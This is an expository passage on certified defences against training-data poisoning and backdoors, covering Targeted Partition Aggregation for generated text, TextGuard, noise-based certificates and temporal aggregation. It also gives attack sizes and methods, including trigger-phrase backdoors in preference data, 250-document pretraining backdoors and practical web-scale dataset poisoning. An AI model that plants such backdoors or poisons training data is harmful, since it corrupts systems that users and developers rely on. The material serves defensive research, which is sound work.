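The certificates so far protect one label per input. A language model instead generates a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker may want to change a quantity in a recipe or make an agent call the wrong program. Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), a method from February 2026, extends partition voting to generated text. The defender splits the fine-tuning data into k disjoint partitions, fine-tunes a copy of the same pretrained model on each, and has the k copies vote on the output.

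### Why a classifier's certificate does not carry over

Choosing the next token is a classification problem with the vocabulary as the classes, so the ordinary partition certificate works for the first token of an answer. It doesn't work for the eighth token by itself, because the votes on that token depend on the previous seven, which the certificate assumes stay the same. An attacker who can change the second token also changes the text that all later votes depend on.

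Treating the whole answer as one class removes this dependence but creates too many classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token answers. Models that agree on the content will usually word it differently, so their votes are split among many answers and the vote gap nearly disappears.

Defenders also don't always need the text to stay exactly the same. In a laboratory procedure, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 may matter, but a cleaning tip can begin with "To" instead of "You" without harming anyone. TPA's developers therefore distinguish two properties. Let g(D, x) be the token that the vote adds to the text x after training on D.

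- The token is stable at radius r if g(D′, x) = g(D, x) for every dataset D′ within r changes of D.
- The token is valid at radius r, with respect to a harmful token t, if g(D′, x) ≠ t for every such D′.

Validity is easier to certify because the attacker has to produce one particular token instead of any different one. However, a validity certificate covers only the wording the defender has listed, so a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "add ammonia to the bleach".

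### Counting votes against one unwanted token

Suppose 20 models vote on the word after "mix bleach with". "Water" gets 9 votes, "cold" 7, "warm" 3 and "ammonia" 1, and "ammonia" loses all ties. "Water" leads "cold" by two votes and wins a tie with it, so "water" still wins if any one model changes its vote.

Making ammonia win takes more. The attacker's best plan is to take votes from whichever word is leading and give them to ammonia.

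| Votes changed | Water | Cold | Warm | Ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Five changes produce only a tie with water, so the validity radius is 5. Comparing ammonia only with water would give a radius of 4, because it would leave out the votes the attacker must also take from cold.

In general, let v be the number of votes for the unwanted token and V(c) the number for each other token c. After r changes, the unwanted token has at most v + r votes, so every other token must end with at most v + r − 1. The attack fails if bringing them all down to that level takes more than r votes:

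Σ max(0, V(c) − v − r + 1) > r.

The certified radius is the largest r that satisfies this inequality. Like deep partition aggregation (DPA), it assumes the worst case, in which one change controls a model's vote. Altering an example counts as two changes if it moves the example to another partition, and as one otherwise.

The published formula for TPA leaves out a subtraction. It gives the unwanted token's final number of votes, which equals the number of changed votes only if the token started with none. In a vote of 11 to 9, two changes reverse the result, but the formula returns about ten. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their validity figures are too high wherever the unwanted token already had votes.

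### From one token to a conversation

To generate a longer text, the defender has all k models vote on the first token, adds the winner to the text, and repeats the vote for each later token. The stability radius of the passage is the smallest radius among its tokens.

1. If the attacker makes no more changes than this smallest radius, the first token stays the same.
2. The models then vote on the second token after the same text as before. The second token's certificate therefore applies, and it also stays the same.
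3. The same argument covers every later token in turn.

For validity, the models vote at each position as if the answer already contained the harmful text up to that point. TPA again uses the smallest radius, which is stricter than necessary for ruling out a complete phrase. The attacker must win at every position, so blocking a single token is enough, and the largest radius would therefore also be a valid bound.

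Like DPA, TPA needs deterministic models, but language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens. The defender must either always take each model's most likely token or fix the random numbers in advance. TPA's certification tests on preference data used temperatures of 0.25 and 0.15, so those certificates depend on fixed random numbers.

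Voting on every token is slow because no model can continue until all the others have voted. In the phrase version, each model generates several tokens independently, and the models then vote on the whole phrase as a single class. Phrases of five tokens reduce the computation for validity by a factor of about five, since the defender prompts each model once per phrase instead of once per token. Longer phrases, however, spread the votes across more candidates.

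In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases often had larger radii than earlier ones. Many answers had turned into standard refusals by then, especially when each model was trained on little data. A large radius therefore does not mean that an answer is useful, since a model that refused every question would be perfectly stable.

The multi-turn version applies collective certificates to several prompts at once. These certificates assume that the attacker must use one poisoned dataset against all the inputs. For example, if a user replies "Are you sure?", the attacker has to make the model repeat the harmful advice. The multi-turn version helps only if the attack must succeed on every turn, so it doesn't protect a user who acts on the first answer or an agent that deletes a file on its first call. The calculation also treats the prompts as fixed, but in a real conversation a different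 first answer may lead to a different second question.

### Choosing among tools

TPA's largest radii come from a test in which a model had to choose the right tool for a request. The tools used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside programs. The researchers kept the 150 most common tools in a public dataset, which left 50,000 training examples, and split these into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each partition using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

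The median radius was 249, or 0.5 percent of the training data. The developers define the radius as the smallest number of changes that might succeed, so the proof covers up to 248 changes. Every other tool counted as an unsafe output, which makes this test close to ordinary classification among 150 options. The certificate covers the agent's choice of tool, but not the instructions it then gives the tool.

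| Method | Accuracy | Median radius | Time per answer on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | none | 0.3 s |
| Vote, all layers fine-tuned | 67% | 249 | 150 s |
| Vote, last three layers fine-tuned | 54% | 163 | about 25 s |

The vote takes 500 times as long as a single model because the GPU runs the models one after another. Running them in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers makes the vote up to 5.9 times faster, presumably because all 500 models share the other 13 layers, which then run only once per step.

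CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training examples, but DPA's median radius there was only 9 with networks trained from scratch. The main difference is the pretrained model. Each of the 500 models received fewer training examples than there are tools, so most of its ability must come from pretraining. Even so, for at least half of the requests, nearly all of the models chose the same tool. As with pretrained image features, the certificate does not cover the pretraining data.

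The vote also chose the wrong tool for a third of the requests, and a large radius does not make those choices correct.

### Preference tuning

A second test used preference data, in which each prompt comes with two answers and training makes the model favour one of them. The researchers divided Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset into 20 partitions and fine-tuned three small models on each. The table shows the share of prompts for which the answer's first token is certifiably stable, then the average number of tokens certified from the start of the answer.

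| Model | Vote | First token, r = 1 | First token, r = 5 | First token, r = 9 | Tokens, r = 1 | Tokens, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | plain | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | plain | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | plain | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
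| Qwen1.5-4B | run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 1.3 |

With 20 models, a plain vote can certify nine changes only if it is almost unanimous. The run-off vote of Rezaei and colleagues, which adds a second round between the top two options, helps much more here than on images, where it gained a few points. One likely reason is that an answer can begin with many different words. Suppose 15 of 20 models vote for "I", the other five each choose a different word, and "I" wins all ties. The plain certificate covers seven changes. If "I" beats each of the five words 19 to 1 head to head, the run-off certificate covers nine.

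Even with the run-off, the certificate covers only about eight tokens against a single change. That may be enough to certify that an answer begins with a refusal, but not to certify a paragraph of instructions.

The unsafe text used to assess validity was the more helpful but potentially harmful answer in each pair. With five changes to the training data, the first token was valid for 96 to 99 percent of prompts, depending on the model. With nine changes, this fell to between 26 and 55 percent. On average, the certificates ruled out the unsafe continuation for 20 to 25 tokens with one change and for eight or nine tokens with nine changes.

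The collective version gives much higher figures at nine changes, with 93 to 99 percent of first tokens valid and horizons of 21 to 23 tokens. These figures are for batches of 100 prompts, so, as with images, the collective version adds no protection for any single prompt.

The collective percentages also look too high. For Gemma2-2B, the individual certificates leave about 74 of 100 prompts open to nine changes. Nine changes can barely overturn a vote with 17 models for a safe token, none for the unsafe one and three for others. About one in seven of the possible choices of nine models would overturn it, and the share is larger for closer votes. An attacker who picked nine models at random would therefore overturn about ten of the 74 prompts on average, and the best choice would do at least as well. The reported collective figure implies that fewer than five can be overturned. One possible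 cause is that the printed integer program treats every model not yet voting for the unsafe token as immune to attack, which contradicts the accompanying proof.

### An attack far above the certified budget

The developers also ran a real backdoor attack on the preference data. They altered about 10 percent of the training pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". This poisoned thousands of pairs, so with 20 partitions practically every model trains on some of them, and a certificate for at most nine changes gives no protection.

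The vote nevertheless reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four topics and two temperatures. Success is how much more often the topic appears in answers to prompts with the trigger than in a clean model's answers. For OLMo-1B and Tesla at a temperature of 0.8, it fell from 48.9 to 5.7 percent, the highest rate under voting. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, it fell from 40.5 to 2.9 percent.

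A plausible explanation is that a poisoned word enters the text only if it wins the vote at a particular position, and models that would all eventually mention Tesla may do so in different places. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from voting, because the single model trained for 5,000 steps on all the data, while each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps on its own partition. A model may learn the association less well with a twentieth of the training. Comparing the vote with one model trained for 250 steps would separate the two effects.

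The attack also came from a benchmark designed for single models. An attacker who expects a vote could use the same sentence in every poisoned answer, so that the models agree on where to put the word. The result is therefore good evidence that voting works against this attack, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compares several defences against backdoors whose poisoned examples carry correct labels and finds that a variant of DPA works best. The main drawback it reports is the computation needed to train k classifiers.

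### Counting trigger words instead of examples

Text also allows a certificate whose size does not depend on the number of poisoned examples. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words of each text into groups instead of dividing the set of texts.

1. A hash function assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of a few groups, so a given word is always in the same group.
2. For each group, the defender reduces every training text to its words from that group, sorts them in a fixed order and keeps the text's label.
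3. One classifier trains on each group's reduced texts.
4. The defender splits a test text in the same way, and each classifier votes based on its own words.

A backdoor with one trigger word can affect only one classifier, even if the attacker has put the word into a third of the training texts. The prediction therefore does not change as long as the number of trigger words is at most half the vote gap, with the same tie rule as in DPA. Sorting the words also defeats triggers that rely on word order. Because the defender splits the test text too, the guarantee covers inputs that contain the trigger.

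Pei and colleagues compared TextGuard with DPA and bagging on film reviews (SST-2), offensive language (HSOL) and news topics (AG's News). The attacker uses one trigger word and labels the poisoned texts with the class of his choice. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Training texts | DPA, 1% poisoned | Bagging, 1% poisoned | TextGuard, 1% poisoned | TextGuard, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
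| SST-2 | 6,920 | 0% | 0% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| HSOL | 5,823 | 12.4% | 5.2% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
| AG's News | 108,000 | 0% | 0% | 75.9% | 75.0% |

At 10 percent poisoning, DPA and bagging certify nothing on any of the three datasets. One percent of HSOL is 58 texts, so to certify against even that much poisoning, DPA would need at least 116 partitions of about 50 texts each.

Splitting the words lowers accuracy because each classifier sees only part of every text. With seven groups on HSOL and correctly labelled poison, accuracy without a trigger was 83 percent, compared with about 95 percent for an undefended classifier. Certified accuracy was 64 percent for one trigger word, 40 percent for two and 15 percent for three, which is the most that seven groups can certify.

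The guarantee also doesn't cover the damage from wrong labels. If the attacker relabels texts, the proof compares the prediction with that of a classifier trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger. Pei and colleagues chose the relabelled texts at random in their certified tests, and an attacker could choose more harmful ones. Some attacks paraphrase whole sentences into a particular style instead of inserting a few fixed words. On HSOL, one such attack still succeeded 41 to 44 percent of the time against a version of TextGuard that has higher accuracy but no proof.

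That version also shows why a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works. When Pei and colleagues deliberately placed three trigger words in three different groups, the attack's success rate rose from 10 to 23 percent with relabelled poison.

In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) use randomized smoothing to seek certificates against backdoors in language models. TextGuard is limited to classification. A sorted list of a seventh of the words in a news story may be enough to recognise its topic, but a model trained on such lists could not write a news story.

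### When a whole source is untrustworthy

Companies often buy fine-tuning data from several suppliers, and a malicious supplier can poison everything it delivers. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, point out that a limit on the number of poisoned examples does not describe this attacker. They train one model on each supplier's data, assuming that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted behaviour.

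The models then jointly rewrite the answers in the training data. In the simplest version, each next token gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and the defender rescales these values to sum to 1. A token that only one model favours therefore stays unlikely. The defender then trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rewritten answers, so that users need to run only one model instead of the whole ensemble.

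In one test, two models learned to end every answer with a joke, but each learned to begin with its own odd prefix. The new model kept the jokes and mostly dropped the prefixes. In another test, the method preserved a model's ability to classify user requests while reducing the unsafe medical advice it had learned to give during fine-tuning.

These results are empirical. Partition voting could certify robustness to malicious suppliers if each partition held one supplier's data, and the radius would be measured in suppliers instead of examples. With five suppliers, even a unanimous vote could withstand only two malicious ones.

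A certified vote could also be used to rewrite the training answers for a single model, which would solve the problem of slow answers. The proof would also apply to this model if every rewritten answer were stable from first token to last, because the model's training data would then be the same with or without the poison. Certificates that cover about eight tokens against one change fall far short of this requirement.

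## Why backdoor attacks usually exceed the certified radius

A backdoor has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen, so the model must learn a general link between the trigger and the unwanted behaviour from the poisoned examples. This usually takes many more examples than getting one particular input misclassified, and often more than a certificate covers. Most certificates also assume a fixed test input, but a backdoor attacker changes the test input by adding the trigger.

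### How many examples the attacks use

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, ran a targeted attack and a backdoor attack on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, using 3 million captioned pictures from the web as training data. For the targeted attack, they inserted copies of one picture with captions that described a different object. Three such pairs made the model choose the wrong class, out of 1,000, with a probability of 40 percent. For the backdoor, they pasted a trigger, the small checkerboard patch used in the early BadNets attack, onto many different pictures and gave them captions of the target class. The backdoor worked half the time with 300 pairs, a hundred times as many as in the targeted attack. Carlini and Terzis wrote that earlier clean-label attacks usually poisoned about 1 percent of the training data, which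 would be 500 pictures on CIFAR-10.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This is possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger.

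An attacker can probably place a few hundred documents in a web collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two attacks that guarantee this and examines their feasibility on ten popular datasets. The first works because the content behind an entry in many datasets can change after the entry is listed. The second edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, so that moderators undo the edit too late. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

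The table compares these attacks with the best median radii of deep partition aggregation (DPA) on two image datasets. All counts are insertions. In the attack rows, the last column gives the number of partitions needed to certify a unanimous vote, whichever class wins ties. In the DPA rows, it gives the number Levine and Feizi used.

| | Training set | Examples | Share | Partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
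| Attack: clean-label backdoor of typical size on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 500 | 1% | 1,001 |
| Attack: backdoor on CLIP | 3 million pairs | 300 | 0.01% | 601 |
| Attack: one chosen picture, CLIP | 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | 7 |
| Attack: gibberish backdoor, 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.0035% of tokens | 501 |
| Attack: gibberish backdoor, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | 501 |
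| Median radius, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 9 | 0.018% | 50 |
| Median radius, MNIST | 60,000 images | 509 | 0.85% | 3,000 |

Comparing the radius and the attack as shares of their datasets would be misleading, because a radius grows with the dataset only if the partitions stay the same size. The CIFAR-10 radius is 0.018 percent of its dataset, and the same share of CLIP's 3 million pairs would be 540, more than the 300 used in the backdoor attack. But each CIFAR-10 partition held 1,000 images, and 1,000 captioned pictures are far too few to train a model like CLIP. Comparing an attack with a certificate therefore requires both the number of poisoned examples and the amount of data each base classifier needs.

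The attack sizes are also not minimum sizes, since a better attack than the one with 500 images might need only 100.

### What it would take to cover them

A certified radius cannot exceed half the number of partitions, so covering 500 insertions on CIFAR-10 takes about 1,000 partitions of 50 images each. With that many partitions, Levine and Feizi's vote was right on only 45 percent of test images, and the certificate would cover 500 insertions only for images on which all the networks agree. If the vote splits 80 to 20 percent, the defender needs about 1,670 partitions of 30 images each. Covering alterations instead of insertions doubles these partition counts.

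Certifying a language model against 250 poisoned documents requires 501 separately pretrained models. If the defender divides the 260 billion training tokens among them, each model gets about 520 million. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which Souly and colleagues also used, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Training all 501 would take much less computation than training the large model, but their combined vote would not replace it. Giving every model its own 260 billion tokens would take 130 trillion tokens and 501 times the computation.

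If the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs stays near 250 as datasets grow, more data helps a defender who keeps model size fixed, because twice the data allows twice the partitions and twice the certified radius. An ensemble of 501 models with 600 million parameters each would need about 6 trillion tokens. But developers use additional data to train larger models rather than more small ones.

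Fine-tuning takes less compute to protect, because every base model can start from the same pretrained network. The ensemble of 500 models that chose among software tools had a median radius of 248 changes to its 50,000 training examples, so an attack with 250 fine-tuning examples would slightly exceed that radius.

### Attacks that fall inside a radius

The targeted attack on CLIP is small enough for a certificate to cover. Seven models, each trained on about 430,000 pairs, could cover three inserted pairs if they all agreed. Carlini and Terzis also tried a set of 15 million pairs, where 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20 percent of the time. Covering those would take 31 models, each trained on about 480,000 pairs. Carlini and Terzis trained no ensembles, so it is not known whether models trained on so few pairs would agree on enough pictures.

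The attack that flips 23 labels on the dog and fish pictures is also small enough to certify against, since label smoothing kept 81 percent certified accuracy against that many flips.

Certificates come closest to covering a typical backdoor attack on handwritten digits, where DPA's median radius of 509 covers any attack that inserts up to 0.85 percent of the training set. A typical attack inserts 1 percent, or 600 digits, which is slightly too many for the median digit. With 3,000 partitions, DPA could certify up to 1,500 insertions for digits where the vote is clear enough. The certificate must also hold for the digit with the trigger on it.

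### The certificate must be for the triggered input

Suppose 50 models trained on clean data vote 40 to 10 for the correct class of a photograph, and this class wins ties. The certified radius is 15. When the attacker adds a trigger patch to the photograph, the same models vote only 30 to 20, perhaps because the patch hides part of the object. The radius is now 5, and six well-placed insertions into the training data change the vote to 24 to 26. The certificate for the original photograph still holds, but the attacker never wanted to change that prediction, since a good backdoor avoids notice by leaving inputs without the trigger alone.

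When the model is in use, the defender receives the photograph with the trigger already on it and can certify the prediction for that exact input. After the six insertions, the wrong class leads by 26 to 24, so the radius is at most 1, and a defender who wants protection against six changes will not rely on the prediction. If the attacker had made only three insertions, the correct class would lead by 27 to 23, but the defender would still not rely on the prediction because its radius would be only 2.

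A large enough radius rules out poisoning as the cause of the prediction, but the trigger could still mislead models trained on clean data. Wang and Feizi explicitly assume that the trigger does not mislead clean models when they say that voting defences protect against backdoors. This assumption is reasonable for a small patch with no special design. It fails if the attacker searches for a pattern that misleads clean models, but then the attacker does not need to poison the training data.

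Published curves of certified accuracy are usually based on test images without a trigger, so they don't show how many triggered images a defender could certify. Researchers can measure this by adding a trigger to every test image, but the result holds only for that trigger.

### Noise on the training data and the test input

A joint certificate covers every trigger up to a given size. It proves that

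g(D, x) = g(D′, x′) whenever d(D, D′) ≤ r and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ,

where x′ is the input with the trigger and ‖x − x′‖ is usually the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The defender can compute the certificate at the received input, and the guarantee then extends to the original without the trigger.

An early attempt, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), showed that randomized smoothing can provide such certificates in theory, but found existing additive-noise methods of limited use. *RAB* (2020) makes N noisy copies of the whole training set and trains a classifier on each. The two-class certificate below is for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel of the training images and the test input.

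1. Suppose the attacker alters r training images by a length of at most ε each, and adds a trigger of length at most ρ. The total length of all changes is at most √(rε² + ρ²).
2. Gaussian noise hides a change of total length t well if t is small compared with σ. If the winning class has probability p, the change can reduce it at most to the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z(p) − t/σ, where z(p) is the value it stays below with probability p.
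3. The winner therefore keeps a majority as long as √(rε² + ρ²) < σ·z(p).

The noise has to grow with the square root of the number of poisoned images. If all 10,000 models agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least about 0.9993, so z(p) is about 3.2. With ε = ρ = 1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 1 is as large as the entire range from black to white, but it certifies robustness to at most nine poisoned images. For 260 images, or 2 percent of the 1s and 7s in MNIST, σ would have to exceed 5, and no digit would be recognisable.

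*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures, to remove much of the noise before training so that it does less harm. The proof still holds because processing noisy images cannot make two datasets easier to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 92 to 58 percent, depending on the amount of noise. Training the 10,000 models took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. The certificate covers a limited total change to the training images and does not include noise on the test input, so a trigger needs separate protection.

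### Why subsampling reduces the noise

Rose and Oprea train each model on a small random subsample, so most poisoned images are not in a given model's training data, and the noise has to mask only the few that are. They calculate the certificate in three steps.

1. Pair every possible subsample before the attack with the one drawn from the same positions afterwards. The two are equally likely.
2. If s of the m examples in the subsample are poisoned, the two versions differ by a total length of at most √(sε² + ρ²).
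3. The overall difference between the two distributions is at most the average of the differences over all pairs. Since only s matters, the calculation needs m + 1 cases instead of n^m subsamples.

For example, suppose 2 percent of the training images are poisoned and each model draws 50 images. Each model then draws one poisoned image on average, and 64 percent of the models draw at least one. Plain bagging assumes that the attacker controls all of these models, so it certifies nothing. If σ = 1, ε = 1 and there is no trigger, many of the poisoned subsamples are hard to distinguish from clean ones, so the attack can shift the vote by at most 0.29 instead of 0.64. This bound certifies any prediction with a probability gap above 0.58.

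Adding a trigger of length 1 raises the bound to 0.50 because every model receives the test input, even if it wasn't trained on poison. That bound is just too high for this simple calculation to certify anything. Rose and Oprea's method measures the difference between the distributions more precisely, so it can still certify nearly unanimous votes in such a case.

One experiment used clean-label backdoors on the digits 1 and 7, with ε and ρ both equal to 1. With 2 percent of the training images poisoned, certified accuracy was above 45 percent, while RAB's certificates were trivial beyond 0.5 percent. The comparison shows how much subsampling helps, but a certified accuracy of 45 percent is not useful in itself, because always answering with the same digit scores about 50 percent.

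The bound on the trigger is also strict. A length of 1 lets the attacker turn a single pixel from black to white, or change all 784 pixels by about 4 percent of the range. Four fully changed pixels have a length of 2. Carlini and Terzis's 16-by-16-pixel patch has a length of about 14 if it changes each colour value by half the range. The certificate therefore suits faint triggers spread over an image, not visible patches. In Rose and Oprea's tests of poisoning without a trigger, raising the allowed change to the training images from length 1 to length 2 removed nearly all the advantage over plain bagging on MNIST.

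If the attacker can also relabel images, the defender has to add noise to the labels, which does more damage than noise on pixels because each example has only one label. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. In the task with 1s and 7s, strong noise on pixels and labels extended the certificates to 3.5 percent of the training set, but only for attacks that put no trigger on the test input.

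BagFlip (Zhang et al., 2022) also combines subsampling with noise. It replaces randomly chosen pixel values and labels with random ones, and its certificate limits the number of changed pixels instead of the length of the change. This suits a patch that completely changes a few pixels, but does not help against a faint change to every pixel. According to Rose and Oprea, BagFlip can handle relabelled examples only if a pixel has as many possible values as there are classes, so it cannot certify against relabelling for black-and-white digits in ten classes. Their method reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly and removes this restriction.

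### Partitions with a noisy test input

The defender can also use separate methods for the training data and the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines such methods through privacy profiles, which describe how well a random procedure hides a change. For example, the defender can combine DPA with Gaussian noise on the test image. Let p be the winning class's share of the votes, averaged over all k models and the noise.

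1. In the worst case, r insertions or deletions reach r partitions whose models always voted for the winner. Among the untouched models, the winner's share is then q = (p − r/k)/(1 − r/k).
2. A trigger of length ρ lowers this share at most to Φ(z(q) − ρ/σ), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below u.
3. The winner keeps a majority of all votes if (1 − r/k) · Φ(z(q) − ρ/σ) > 1/2.

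With 100 partitions, the winning share must exceed 60 percent to certify against ten insertions, 69 percent for a trigger half as long as σ, and 76.5 percent for both together. Covering both is harder but still possible. The defender can estimate p without extra models by running the same 100 on many noisy copies of the test image. These models can be trained on data without noise, although networks usually classify noisy images better if they have trained on some.

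Private training can similarly be combined with Gaussian noise on the test image. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, private training alone certified about 26 insertions or deletions at a winning probability of 0.9. With noise of standard deviation σ on the image, the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts from poison and trigger. If the winning probability stays at 0.9, a trigger with an L2 norm of σ/2 reduces the radius to about 24, and one with a norm of σ reduces it to about 16. In practice, the noise on the image will also lower the winning probability.

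Results for both combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are published as curves. In another test on MNIST, the attacker could slightly shift a limited number of training images and add a trigger of length 0.2, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by a fifth of its range. Unlike Rose and Oprea's certificates, these joint certificates cover general insertions and deletions, but they still allow only a small trigger.

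### Counting corrupted features

A visible patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, possibly in thousands of training images. *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) therefore divides the pixels, rather than the images, among the models. Each model trains on all the images but sees only its assigned pixels, in training and at test time. A corrupted pixel can change only one vote, even if the attacker controls that pixel in every training image and in the test input. Half the vote gap thus gives a radius in pixels, and a pixel corrupted in both the training images and the test input counts once. TextGuard applies the same idea to words.

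On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 13 pixels with a clean accuracy of 62 percent, and on MNIST it was 12 pixels with 87 percent. Both results use the run-off vote between the top two classes. The CIFAR-10 ensemble had 115 models, so each saw about nine of the 1,024 pixels. These were spread evenly across the image, which worked much better than random selection because neighbouring pixels contain similar information. With 180 models, 41 percent of predictions were correct and certified against changes to any 25 pixels, enough to cover a 5 by 5 patch. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that RAB's certificates on CIFAR-10 correspond to at most three freely changed pixels across the training and test data combined.

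This certificate covers poisoning of the entire dataset, but only if the trigger is in the same place in every poisoned image. A 3 by 3 patch that is always in the upper left corner corrupts nine pixel positions, which is below the median radius. If the attacker puts the patch in a different place each time, the poisoned images together corrupt nearly all 1,024 positions, and the certificate no longer applies. Carlini and Terzis consider both kinds of placement.

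The main theorem also assumes correct labels and a fixed set of training examples. Every model uses all the labels, so relabelling or inserting a single image could affect every vote. The method is better suited to data in which each feature comes from a different source. In a network of weather sensors, for example, an attacker who has taken over one sensor can falsify its reading in every record but cannot change the other readings.

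### Counting months instead of examples

An attacker on the open web can often post 10,000 documents almost as easily as 250, so any limit on their number may be too low. But the attacker can't go back and post them a year earlier. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses this constraint to certify against attacks of limited duration, however many examples they contain. Its method, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each month on the data from the last n months and predicts by a vote among the latest k models.

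An attack that lasts τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. For every window of this length, the defender removes the window's votes and gives that many votes to the strongest rival. If the winner stays ahead in every window, no attack of that duration can change the prediction. The same method certifies against attacks that began at most τ months ago. These can affect only the τ newest models, so the defender has to check only one window.

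Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published between 2012 and 2017 in 41 categories. A model trained on only the latest month classified 54 percent of headlines correctly. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, a sizeable share of these headlines were certified against attacks that lasted up to six to nine months, or that began up to eight to eleven months earlier. Training each model on more months of data weakens the guarantee. With 12 months per model, a one-month attack affects half of the 24 models.

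Older models are also less accurate on current events. Accuracy on world news fell from 59 percent for models trained on one month of data to 26 percent for those trained on a year, while accuracy on travel headlines rose with more data. The method requires little extra training if a company already trains a new model each month, because the old models can keep voting.

Grouping documents by date could reduce the number of language models needed. If all 250 poisoned documents appear in the same month, three models trained on separate months could be enough, because the two clean models could outvote the poisoned one. Partitions that ignore dates require 501 models. Each model would still need enough data from its own period, and the certificate would still have to apply to the input with the trigger.

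The dates must also be reliable. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker can delay an example but cannot backdate it. A web page can keep its original publication date after someone replaces its content, so the defender has to record when each version was first collected. Even with reliable dates, an attacker can defeat the certificate by spreading 250 documents over two years, which is enough to reach all 24 monthly models.
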